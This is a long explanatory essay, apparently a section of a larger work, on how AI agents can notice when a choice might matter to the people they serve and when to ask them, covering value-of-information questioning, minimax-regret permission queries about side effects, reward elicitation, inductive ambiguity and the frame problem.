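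Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how an agent should notice that a request is ambiguous and when it should stop asking questions. Their formula subtracts a penalty from the information gain of each question, but to use it as a stopping rule, the agent has to compare bits of information with somebody's time. It therefore has to know how many minutes a bit is worth, which depends on what the person stands to lose if the agent guesses wrong.

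### Trivial doubts and serious ones

Suppose the robot beside the wall also doesn't know whether its principal would like its status light to be blue or green, and considers the two equally likely. The answer would give it one bit of information, while the answer about the cat, whose probability is 0.3, would give it about 0.88 bits. A robot that ranks questions by information gain therefore asks about the light first. But if the wrong colour means a loss of 0.01, the answer about the light is worth 0.005, compared with 0.7 for the answer about the cat.

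Questions about unlikely harms score even lower. Resolving a one-in-a-thousand doubt yields about 0.011 bits on average, whether the danger is a scratched wall or a house fire. The programming problems don't expose this weakness because all programs that fail the hidden tests count as equally bad.

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) describe a robot that is learning to put away dishes. It has learned where each dish goes but not how high to carry it, so if it chooses questions only for how informative the answers will be, it asks only about height. They report that onlookers often find questions chosen this way arbitrary and misleading.

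Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is mathematically a special case of value of information. It is the case where the agent is rewarded for being sure what the principal wants, instead of for doing the task, and asking questions carries no penalty. That reward doesn't depend on whether the agent's certainty is useful.

They also compared the two rules on ambiguous questions like those a user might ask a chatbot. Both agents ran on the same small language model, and another model played the user. The agent that used value of information reached its highest correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions. The agent that used information gain asked as many as nine and never scored above 0.54. The difference in correctness is tiny, so the main benefit of using value of information was that the user had fewer questions to answer.

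The first agent also adapted when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. It needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total. The other agent needed 6.9 at its best, though it was slightly more accurate (0.58 against 0.57). When a mistake is easy to correct, as with a chatbot's answer but not with the cat, L is small and it makes sense for the agent to act first and let the user complain.

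The stakes mattered more in an experiment by Dong and colleagues, where an agent played guessing games worth 1 point for naming the right animal and 10 for making the right medical diagnosis. Each question deducted 0.05 points. They compared this agent, which weighed the stakes, with one that kept asking until it was 90% confident. In one animal game, the agent that weighed the stakes guessed "alpaca" after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident. The other agent asked nine more questions and gave the same answer. In a medical game, the agent with the 90% threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The agent that weighed the stakes still valued another question at 0.70 points, so it kept asking and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

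These examples are hand-picked, but the broader results support the same conclusion. Dong and colleagues tested their method on 20 combinations of task, model and penalty per question. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each combination. It did badly when the penalty was high. In the guessing game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a penalty of 0.2 per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that accurately estimates the value of its questions should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so this one was probably overestimating that value.

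### Where the stakes come from

None of this shows that an agent can work out the stakes by itself. In the guessing game, Dong and colleagues told the agent that a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as an animal. The agent used those numbers well, but the robot in the cat example has no such numbers.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues come closer with the ambiguous questions, because their agent has a language model judge how well an answer would serve each thing the user might have meant. The agent's estimate of the stakes therefore depends on what the model has already learned about what people want. In a second test, the agent planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences. It satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask about them, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. But the score was the share of preferences satisfied,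 so "use non-dairy milk" counted as much as "serve beverages first". The first matters far more to somebody with a milk allergy, and an agent that treats the two alike may ask about the wrong one.

A designer could instead have the agent assume that stakes are high until it learns otherwise. If the robot sets L to 100 for everything it doesn't understand, it will ask about or refrain from any action with more than a 0.2% chance of harm. This protects the cat, and each unnecessary question loses only 0.2, but a robot that understands very little will ask many unnecessary questions.

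A commenter on Armstrong's argument defended this kind of caution with the case of Alice, a human who wants to help an alien. Armstrong thought that if the alien were strange enough, Alice could only project human assumptions onto it. The commenter replied that she would first learn how the alien thinks, and would be very conservative until she had. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very unusual values, such as believing that saying one particular word was the worst thing that could happen.

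Caution protects Alice only if she can tell which actions to be cautious about. She would think twice before draining the alien's lake, because a change that large might well matter to anyone who lives beside it, but she would say hello without hesitating. To avoid the forbidden word, she would have to consider it possible that a word could do harm, and nothing about the word would suggest that. Human values are less peculiar than the alien's, but a robot that knows nothing about them would have no reason to treat moving six centimetres towards a cat differently from any other small movement.

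## Is noticing that a choice might matter easier than knowing what to do?

The robot that thought cats hardly mattered moved without asking. A stricter rule would have stopped it. Under that rule, a robot changes nothing without permission, and asks when it lacks permission for a change that would help with its errand. To follow the rule, a robot has to know what its actions change, but not how much anyone minds. If the rule works, a robot can notice that a choice might matter to its principal without knowing what the principal would choose.

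The rule's obvious drawback is the number of questions it requires, since nearly every action changes something. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) show how a robot can follow the rule while asking about very little.

### The switch, the carpet and the boxes

Their robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It describes the world with a list of features, such as its own position, whether each door is open, where each box stands and whether the carpet is clean. Each feature has one of three labels:

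- *Free:* the robot knows that it may change this feature. Its own position and the switch are free.
- *Locked:* the robot knows that it must never change this feature.
- *Unknown:* the robot doesn't know whether its principal would mind.

The robot treats unknown features as locked until the principal permits a change. In the example, the unknown features are a carpet, three doors (d1, d2 and d3) and three boxes (b1, b2 and b3). Some boxes might hold something fragile, and only the principal knows which ones do.

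The quickest route to the switch crosses the carpet and dirties it. The next quickest goes through d1, which is already open, then pushes b1 out of the way and opens d2. A slightly slower plan moves b2 instead of b1. The slowest of the four goes around all the boxes and opens d2.

With seven unknown features, there are 128 possible sets of permissions. The robot could work out the best plan for each set and note what those plans change, but Zhang and colleagues give it a shorter method:

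1. Suppose the principal permits everything. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on a list of things to ask about.
2. Suppose the carpet is locked. The best plan now moves b1 and opens d2, so both go on the list.
3. Try locking other combinations of features on the list. Locking the carpet and b1 leads to the plan that moves b2, and locking b2 as well leads to the walk around the boxes.
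4. Stop when no combination adds anything new.

The robot ends up with four features: the carpet, d2, b1 and b2. They have 16 combinations, but the robot can skip 11 of them, mostly because locking a feature makes no difference if the best plan doesn't change it. It therefore plans five times instead of 128.

Each of the four is a *relevant feature*, one that some best plan would change if the principal allowed it. Box b3 and door d3 are never relevant, because the best plan leaves them alone whatever the principal permits. The robot has no reason to ask about b3, even if the box contains the most valuable thing in the building.

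Zhang and colleagues prove that this search finds a best plan for every set of locked features. For any such set, the robot has already found the best plan for the case where only the features on its list are locked. That plan changes none of the unlisted features, because any feature it changed would be on the list, so it respects all the locks. Adding locks can't make a better plan possible, so this plan is also the best when the whole set is locked.

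Apart from the errand itself, the search doesn't depend on what the principal cares about. The robot would pick out the same four features for someone who treasures the carpet and for someone about to throw it away, though the two would answer its questions differently.

Mistakes in the search are also fairly harmless. If the robot hurries and overlooks a relevant feature, it never asks about that feature and so never gets permission to change it. It may take a slower route, but it won't break anything. But a robot that weighs the stakes and underestimates them, like the one beside the wall, can hurt the cat.

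### Choosing what to ask

Four features may still be too many if the principal will put up with only one short interruption. Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask a single question about a fixed number of features. They choose the question by *minimax regret*, which means picking the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one the robot could have made, given how things turn out.

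Suppose crossing the carpet is worth 10, moving b1 and opening d2 is worth 8, moving b2 and opening d2 is worth 7, and opening d2 alone is worth 5. The robot knows a long detour, worth 2, that changes none of the features it is unsure about. It may ask about two features. For each pair, it looks for the set of permissions under which asking about a different pair would have gained it the most extra value.

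| The robot asks about | Worst case | Value with the best other pair | Value the robot gets | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and d2 | Principal would permit b1 and d2 only | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carpet and b1 | Principal would permit b1 and d2 only | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| b1 and d2 | Principal would permit the carpet only | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Each of the three remaining pairs has a worst-case regret of 6 or 8, so the robot asks about the carpet and d2. The values in the table measure only how well each plan does the errand. The robot doesn't need to know the probability or size of each harm, as it would to calculate the value of information.

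The disadvantage is that the robot can't tell a reasonable question from a silly one. If the quickest route went through a wedding cake, a robot that used minimax regret might well ask about the cake, although anyone could guess the answer. A little knowledge of what people care about would make the question unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 simulated grids of 36 cells. Each had ten randomly placed carpets, and the robot usually preferred to walk on carpet but didn't know which ones it was allowed to dirty. It could always reach the switch along a carpet-free path at the edge. Their method found a minimax-regret question every time, with much less computation than checking every possible question. A faster method that built its question greedily did nearly as well on questions about a few carpets, but less well on longer ones. The advantage was largest when the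 robot had to pick four of ten relevant carpets to ask about. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random choices worked well.

Permission can also come with conditions. For example, the principal might let the robot open d2 if it closes the door afterwards. With the greedy method, a robot allowed two questions used both on the door, asking whether it could open it and whether it could leave it open. With the minimax-regret method, it asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step. But conditions multiply the cases the robot has to plan for, at worst to as many as there are possible states of the world. Zhang and colleagues suggest ignoring some of the conditions in ways that keep the robot safe.

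### When the robot has no safe plan

The detour matters in the 2018 method because it gives the robot a safe plan to improve on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case with no detour. Every route to the switch changes something the robot doesn't know it may change, and standing still doesn't count as success. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a plan it may carry out or proves that there is none. If there is none, it tells the principal.

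In one of their examples, a robot has two plans that change the same feature, and each plan also changes one feature that the other doesn't. There is a 50% chance that the principal permits the shared change and a 60% chance for each of the others. If the robot focuses on the plan most likely to be allowed and asks first about the change most likely to be permitted, it needs 2.24 questions on average to learn whether either plan is allowed. If it asks about the shared change first, it needs only 1.7, because one refusal rules out both plans.

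It can also be better to ask about the shared feature later. If the chance of permission is 90% for the shared feature and 10% for each of the others, a robot that starts with the shared feature needs 2.71 questions on average. A robot that starts with the others needs 2.09, because it will probably get two refusals, which prove that it can't do the errand safely.

To plan its questions well, the robot has to estimate how likely the principal is to say yes about each feature, so knowing something about the principal helps. If its estimates are wrong, it asks more questions than necessary, but it still waits for permission. In the worst case, it has to ask about every relevant feature.

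Zhang and colleagues found that two quick rules for choosing the next question needed close to the fewest possible questions on random grids with 10 to 14 carpets. Finding the best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, so a shortcut is needed well before the problem reaches the size of a real house.

### A good plan from partial knowledge

The robot in these experiments knows how valuable each plan is for the errand and asks only what it may change. The agent in Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) knows how its actions affect the world but has only a rough range for each reward. A reward is the number that measures how good it is to take a given action in a given situation.

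An agent can sometimes identify the best option without knowing the exact rewards. If one job is worth between 6 and 9 and another between 1 and 5, the first is better whatever the exact figures are. The agent can stop asking and choose the first job with zero regret, without narrowing either range.

Regan and Boutilier's agent asks whether a reward is at least b, where b is the midpoint of that reward's current range, so each answer halves the range. To choose which reward to ask about, it compares the plan with the smallest worst-case regret so far to the rival plan that could beat it by the most. It favours rewards that have wide ranges and that one of these two plans would collect often. A reward that neither plan collects doesn't contribute to the current regret.

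In a test of this method on 20 random problems with 50 reward values each, the agent's worst-case regret reached zero in under 100 questions on average, which proved that its plan was optimal. Yet 67.8% of the initial uncertainty remained, measured by the total length of the ranges. The agent asked nothing about most of the values and up to eight questions about a few important ones. It usually had a nearly optimal plan before the 50th question and needed the rest to prove it.

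For comparison, another agent always asked about the widest range. It learned far more about the rewards, cutting the uncertainty to 15.6% of its starting level, but its regret fell more slowly.

A larger problem, with 900 reward values, was how to divide computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and on average the agent asked about only 106.5 of the values, or 12%. Regan and Boutilier helped the agent by assuming that a server never does worse with more resources. The "principals" were the servers, which can work out the value of an allocation by simulation, whereas people generally can't do that for their own preferences.

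*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) used a similar method to choose rental cars for simulated customers. There were about 61 billion possible configurations, and each customer's preferences took 378 numbers to describe. Worst-case regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The program started with information about which attributes of a car affect each other's value.

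These results are direct evidence against one step of the collapse argument. An agent can find the best plan, and prove it is the best, without knowing most of its principal's preferences. But the preferences in these experiments all concern values on a list the agent had from the start, while the collapse argument is about everything people care about.

### When the options change

Suppose a third job turns up, worth between 5 and 8. The first job is worth between 6 and 9, so it could now be the wrong choice, worth as much as 2 less than the third, although nothing about the principal has changed. The agent has to start asking again because it never found out exactly what the first job was worth.

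Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, faced this problem when they looked for better rules for allocating donor hearts. What such rules can achieve depends on donor supply, the patients waiting and current medical practice, all of which change. The researchers point out that a guarantee of low regret for one set of options "does not generally transfer to another." They therefore tried to learn people's preferences, which a planner could reuse whenever the options changed.

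Twenty-six people compared pairs of imaginary results for the whole transplant system. Each result gave figures for six objectives, including the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and how far hearts travel. It took about 40 comparisons on average to estimate the weight a person gave each objective, though one person needed 17 and another 74. The weights correctly predicted 75.8% of the same people's answers to ten new comparisons, or 80% excluding the pairs that people had called too close to decide. Language models that were also given people's written explanations did no better than the weights.

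So learning preferences in a reusable form was practical, but only because there were six objectives and Zilberstein and colleagues assumed that people add them up with a fixed weight for each. They prove that some such assumption is necessary. If the agent knows only that more of an objective is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Their proof uses preferences that treat every way of choosing half of the objectives as a separate case. There are 20 ways with six objectives and about 155 million with thirty. As in Marklund and colleagues' bound, the difficulty comes from preferences where one answer gives no information about the next, and real people are more predictable than that.

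The same problem limits how many questions an agent can avoid by asking only about relevant features. Box b3 is irrelevant while the robot's job is to turn off the switch, but becomes relevant as soon as someone sends the robot to fetch a parcel from behind it. An agent with one errand can ignore most of what its principal cares about, but over years of running a household, more and more features will become relevant to some task. The agent will eventually have to ask about most of them unless it can generalise from earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest a simple form of generalisation, in which the robot need ask about only one box if the same permission is certain to apply to all of them.

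### Two concepts that fit the same examples

An agent can also be unsure what it has been asked to do, as in the story of the photographs of tanks taken on sunny days, which Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes as an old fable. Yudkowsky calls this *inductive ambiguity*, meaning that several fairly simple concepts fit the same examples.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how an agent might notice the ambiguity. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. The category might be all odd numbers, the odd numbers from 3 to 19, or the primes from 3 to 19. A program can find numbers that some of these concepts include and others exclude without knowing which concept its principal has in mind. The number 9 is odd but not prime, and 23 is odd but above 19, so asking about both would identify the category if it is one of these three. With the photographs,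 a program could show the principal a tank under a cloudy sky. Arbital notes that a person in this position might describe the difference in words, or make new pictures if that was easier.

This is a second way in which noticing is easier than knowing, but the program still needs the right candidate concepts. Infinitely many concepts fit any set of examples, including "all odd numbers except 1,001", and a program that considered them all would never finish asking. Yudkowsky restricts the search to simple concepts, but it isn't obvious what counts as simple. He regards "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" as a complicated rule, while a commenter, Emma Borhanian, doubted that it was more complex than "all primes between 3 and 19" with so few examples. To ask sensible questions, the program needs some information about the concepts people use, though not about what they value.

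Yudkowsky also suggests that an AI should stay close to its examples. An AI that has seen twenty burritos should make a very similar one, and it could flag any unusual step for the user to check. Like the rule about unknown features, this lets the AI avoid making a poisonous burrito without anyone having to show it one and label it bad. Christiano preferred to leave such caution to learning, but he still thought techniques for spotting ambiguity could help prevent mistakes.

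### How far the asymmetry holds

Noticing isn't always easier. In *KWIK* learning, short for "knows what it knows", a mathematical model of learning, a program may answer "I don't know" but must never give a wrong answer. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a case where this is extremely hard. Suppose situations differ in 20 yes-or-no properties, which makes 1,048,576 possible situations, and exactly one of them is dangerous. A program that always guesses "safe" makes only one mistake, but a program that must never be wrong might have to see all but one of the situations before it can be sure which one is dangerous.

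This example illustrates a general result. Any program that says "I don't know" at most a certain number of times can guess instead and make no more than that number of mistakes. The reverse is false, because a program that can learn a task with few mistakes may be unable to learn it at all if it must never be wrong. In this model, then, knowing when to ask is harder than being right nearly all the time. But a program that is right nearly all the time can still be unsafe if its one mistake happens in a dangerous situation.

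The robot with the switch avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to judge every possible situation. It considers only the changes that a best plan would make, and it can leave everything else alone. It can do this because Zhang and colleagues give it a great deal of other knowledge:

- It has a complete model of how the world works, so it knows what every action will change. A robot that didn't know its wheels were muddy would never ask about the carpet.
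- It has a list of features that the principal also understands, and it knows from the start that some of them are free to change.
- It knows how well each plan does the errand.
- The principal's answers are true, and an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others.
- Features change only if the robot changes them. In the burning building, your mother's condition gets worse while the robot waits for permission.

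Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Zilberstein and colleagues tested their method with simulated errors in people's answers, and its estimates got worse only gradually as the errors grew. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies minimax regret to an agent that is unsure which of several models of the world is correct. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of step-by-step decisions, which Zhang and colleagues also use. The candidate models can differ in what actions do as well as in what is rewarding, so an agent can use the rule without being certain how the world works, though it still needs a list of these models.

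The list of features is harder to do without, because it already contains some knowledge about values. Someone decided that the robot should track whether the carpet is clean, and that it may change its own position without asking. If the list also included every speck of dust and the wear on every floorboard, each plan would change thousands of unknown features, and the robot would have to ask about them or stand still. To shorten the list sensibly, whoever writes it needs a rough idea of what people might mind, but not of how much they would mind it or what they would choose.

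Noticing that a choice might matter is much easier than knowing what to do, provided the robot has a good list of features. If the list includes the cat's safety as an unknown feature, the robot will ask before it moves six centimetres towards the cat, even if it believes that cats are worthless. If the list contains only doors, boxes and carpets, every proof still holds, but the cat has no protection.

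## What if the thing that matters never occurs to the agent?

The robot with the switch was given its list of features in advance, but an agent in an ordinary house has to work out for itself which of the many things it knows are relevant to what it is about to do, without checking them all. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the *frame problem*. The term originally referred to a much smaller puzzle about logic.

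### What an action leaves alone

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could deduce what would be true after it acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules to illustrate their difficulty: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. If you paint a red object blue and then move it from the house to the garden, anyone would conclude that there is a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour.

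To get the obvious conclusion, a programmer has to state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. These statements are called *frame axioms*. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a world with M kinds of action and N properties needs nearly M × N of them. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is almost 100,000 axioms.

It would be much shorter to state one general rule, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this rule, because the rule has exceptions that nobody can list beforehand, such as moving the object into a pot of paint, and in classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Logicians therefore developed logics in which it can. This was hard, because simple versions led to absurd conclusions even in very simple stories, but the Encyclopedia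 now describes the logical problem as more or less solved.

Even a perfect rule of this kind needs somebody to specify what each action *does* change. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example of making a midnight snack to show how easily that goes wrong. A program assumes that nothing changes except what it has been told will change. It carries a plate of turkey to the table and concludes that the turkey is still in the kitchen, because nobody told it that moving the plate also moves the turkey.

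### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's essay opens with a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb.

Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of a plan before acting. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that its wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb goes off. The next model, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the door, adding thousands of items to the list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

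R2D1 has to consider each consequence before it can decide to ignore it, so the labels save no time. Dennett quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who says logic makes this worse because a program given axioms about relevance still proves all the useless theorems, and then also proves that they are irrelevant.

More knowledge doesn't help either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It knows, for example, that there is a 0.7864 chance that the wheels will make an audible noise, a 0.999996 chance that there will be no live elephants in the room, and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find the fact about the bomb in time, without examining most of what it knows.

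The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought a designer could not specify the right part in advance. The Encyclopedia explains the difficulty with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now bare. A designer could write down what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, which requires knowing which features of the situation are relevant. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called this a "regress of contexts". Fodor went further and argued that anything a person believes might bear on anything else, as it can when scientists test a theory. He called the problem of when to stop thinking Hamlet's problem.

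In another encyclopedia entry, *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) called the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original puzzle. He has a point about the name, since the logicians' solutions did not address Fodor's worry, but an agent that asks questions still faces the wider problem.

### Relevant to what?

Dennett's robots have one advantage over an agent serving somebody else. The bomb threatens the battery, so even a robot that cares only about its battery has a reason to look out for bombs. The side effects a principal would object to may not affect the errand, in which case the errand gives the agent no reason to look for them.

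Suppose a family goes away for a week and asks its household robot to keep the electricity bill down. The robot plans to switch off the freezer. Among the frozen peas is a tub of soup made by a grandmother who died in the spring. There are three ways in which the robot might fail to ask about it:

- *The loss is unforeseen.* The robot doesn't predict that the soup will thaw, perhaps because it doesn't know there is any soup.
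- *The loss is overlooked.* The robot's knowledge implies that the soup will thaw, but also that the peas will thaw, the motor will stop humming and the kitchen will be very slightly cooler. It never singles out the soup.
- *The loss is dismissed.* The robot considers the soup, values it at the price of a tub of soup, and goes ahead.

Better knowledge of human values wouldn't help with an unforeseen loss. The robot could know exactly how much the family treasures that soup and still not realise that it was in the freezer. R1 made this kind of mistake about the bomb. R1D1's mistake was closer to overlooking the bomb, because it was still busy with the walls and the wheels on its way to the right prediction. None of the three robots dismissed the bomb as unimportant, which was the kind of mistake made by the robot that thought cats hardly mattered.

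Overlooking is the awkward case, because the robot might have judged the soup correctly if it had considered it. But something determined which effects the robot would consider. A robot that considers a gas leak but never the hum of the motor is already sorting consequences by how much people care about them, even if no designer wrote down the sorting rule. When it discards an effect as irrelevant, it has judged that nobody would mind that effect. If the rule excludes the soup, the robot can't ask about it, because an agent can only ask about distinctions it draws.

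A good sense of what is relevant to the *errand* doesn't fix this. *Realize What Matters* (2026), a paper on how AI systems can organise very large amounts of information, draws on a theory of *relevance realization* that the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues proposed in 2012. According to the theory, people cope with too much information by focusing on what bears on their current aim, and they refine that focus as they interact with their surroundings because the aim alone doesn't settle what is relevant. If the robot's aim is a low electricity bill, the freezer's power consumption is relevant and the contents of a plastic tub are not. The robot would overlook the soup *because* it was focusing well. It would notice the soup only if it had a wider aim, such as doing what the family would want, and what is relevant to that aim depends on what the family values.

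The strict rule from the robot with the switch, to change nothing without permission, runs into the same difficulty. Fodor invented a property that shows why. A particle is a *fridgeon* whenever his fridge is on. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a robot that kept track of fridgeons would need permission for an astronomical number of changes. Nobody would put fridgeons on the list, but "is a fridgeon" and "is frozen soup" both stop being true when the fridge is unplugged. Physics gives no reason to ask about one and not the other, so the reason has to come from facts about people.

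As with the list of features, the agent may need only a rough idea of what people might mind to know when to ask, so the frame problem only partly supports the collapse argument.

### People get by

The AI researcher Drew McDermott replied in 1987 that people don't check everything either, yet they manage to make sandwiches and run households. He pointed out that people often fail to foresee consequences they had all the information to work out. Perhaps an agent, too, needs only decent shortcuts.

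Dennett agrees that people plan sloppily. He suggests that if they rarely paint themselves into corners, it may be because they remember stories about fools who did, and because they check their progress often. Fodor answered that appealing to shortcuts doesn't explain how a shortcut finds the right things to consider. That is a fair complaint against a theory of the mind, but it matters less to someone building a household robot, who only needs the shortcuts to work.

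There are reasons to think some do. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a program that builds a small model for each new problem, using a procedure learned from text and computer programs to choose what to include. The paper builds on earlier proofs that a small model can approximate one too large to reason with, and on experiments in which people planned as if using such models.

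In an older approach, Minsky and Roger Schank gave programs a stock of stereotypes, standard scenarios that specify what to pay attention to and what to take for granted. Dennett found that such programs behave sensibly while the world fits the scenario. When it doesn't, they blunder on like insects, and a designer has to patch them. A standard scenario for switching off a freezer would presumably include spoiled food and a puddle on the floor, but not the grandmother.

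The comparison with people also has a weakness, because human attention tends to go to what humans care about. Somebody looking after the family's house would use shortcuts too, but they would probably stop at a tub with an old woman's handwriting on it, because they know what it is to lose someone. So although people's success is good evidence that an agent can get by with shortcuts, it is poor evidence that the agent can do so without something like human concerns to guide them.

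### "Is there anything I should avoid?"

An agent could ask its principal to identify what matters. Before the family leaves, the robot asks whether there is anything in the house it should avoid. It doesn't need to have thought of the soup, or even to know that people keep soup for sentimental reasons. If someone mentions the soup, the robot learns both that it exists and that it matters.

But the family hasn't heard the plan, so they now have to search everything they know for whatever might be relevant to it. They might mention the cat and the burglar alarm, but they don't think of the soup because they aren't thinking about the freezer.

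A story by McCarthy, retold by Dennett, shows why this is so hard. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone hears the puzzle and suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. You rule out bridges, and he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When you tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. You can deal with each suggestion as soon as you hear it, but you could never have listed them all beforehand. People usually say "other things being equal" instead, and Dennett remarks that the point of the phrase is that you don't have to spell out which things. An agent that asks an open question is asking its principal to spell them out.

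It works better if the robot describes its plan: "I'm going to switch off the freezer until Sunday. Is that all right?" Whoever put the soup there is then likely to remember it, so the family can catch a loss that the robot didn't foresee. Describing the plan is also more manageable for the robot than predicting its consequences, which have no clear limit, because the plan has a limited number of steps and the robot knows what they are. But the robot still has to describe them in a way that jogs someone's memory. "I'm going to open circuit breaker four" is just as true, but it wouldn't remind anyone of the soup.

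*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies agents in roughly this position. In one example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model has all the information needed for the task but doesn't include what happens to rugs, so the robot pushes the box over a rug and dirties it. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including Zhang and colleagues' questions about locked features, assume that the agent already has some idea of what causes the damage.

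One proposed remedy is for people to approve or correct the robot's actions, or show it a better way, so that it learns a penalty for the side effects. This works only if the robot's model of the world is detailed enough. If the model doesn't distinguish the rug from the bare floor, the robot can't learn a penalty specific to the rug from a complaint about it. Asking an open question has the same limitation, because the robot has to be able to represent the answer.

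In the other remedy, the robot shows a person samples of what it plans to do, and the person changes the surroundings, perhaps by rolling up the rug. The robot never learns that rugs can get dirty, but the person knows this and acts on it. This is close to describing the plan and asking for objections, except that the person deals with the problem directly. It works only if the person can predict from the samples what the robot will do. Saisubramanian and colleagues also consider only side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, so it is acceptable for their methods to miss a few. That may be fine for a dirty rug, which can be cleaned, but not for the soup, which refreezing wouldn't restore.

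### Do language models escape the problem?

Dennett's robots store their knowledge as separate facts and get into trouble when they search it. A language model has no such store. What it learned in training is spread across billions of numerical weights, which it applies to whatever text it receives. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the central mechanism, called attention. For each word or piece of a word, the model computes how much every other piece of the text bears on it and combines the information accordingly. It does this in one step, without first listing what to ignore, so it won't get stuck outside the door as R2D1 did.

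According to the Encyclopedia, the frame problem owes much of its importance in philosophy to the idea that thinking consists of inferences over stored sentences. If minds don't work that way, much of the problem disappears, although some philosophers argue that it also arises for neural networks.

In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), Nicholas Shea argues that networks show how people manage to think of what matters. As Machery (2026) summarises the argument in a review with the same title, extensive training builds assumptions about relevance into a network, which can then apply them all at once with little computation. Shea thinks the human mind contains many specialised systems of this kind, for example for visual imagery. When you hold a concept in mind, you can run these systems as simulations and see what they bring up. No single system covers everything that might matter, but together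 they come close to a search of everything you know.

Machery thinks this may be on the right track but doubts that it solves the problem. These systems find things by similarity, which isn't the same as relevance. Shea allows that context can change which things count as similar, but it has to change them in the *relevant* way, and Machery suspects that this is the frame problem again. In the freezer example, a network could easily group the grandmother's soup both with other soups, because of its ingredients, and with the family photographs, because nobody can replace it. The robot would still have to use the second grouping just before it unplugged the freezer.

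It is also unclear how far Shea's account of people applies to language models. Sarah Fisher discussed whether they have concepts in *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on the book. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea recounts her point that language models lack many of the special systems in which people run simulations, and don't seem to have a map of space or representations tied to sensing and movement. Such a gap would mostly produce unforeseen losses. It may not matter much for the freezer, since plenty of people have written about what happens to frozen food when the power goes off.

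The evidence about performance is mixed. Millière and Buckner cite tests in which the best language models matched people, or came close to a perfect score, on problems of logic and common sense, and others in which a trivial change to an easy puzzle made the models fail, apparently because they were reacting to irrelevant features. Some models that could solve advanced mathematics problems failed variations on the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Much of this work used models that are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how often the best current ones make such mistakes.

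Philosophers also lack an agreed standard for success, so it has been hard to say when anyone has solved the frame problem. Partly for that reason, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turns it into a test for language models. Language models can reach a decision before the bomb goes off, but neither they nor people meet the stricter standard of never missing anything important.

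An agent that asks questions needs only something in between. It has to think of most of the things people usually want to hear about, and language models are well placed to do that because their training text is full of people mentioning those things. But a model that can do this already has broad value knowledge, so the best available answer to the frame problem is incompatible with the strong claim that an agent can start with none. It fits the middle claim quite well, because the model already knows what is common to most households and the family has to supply only what is peculiar to theirs.

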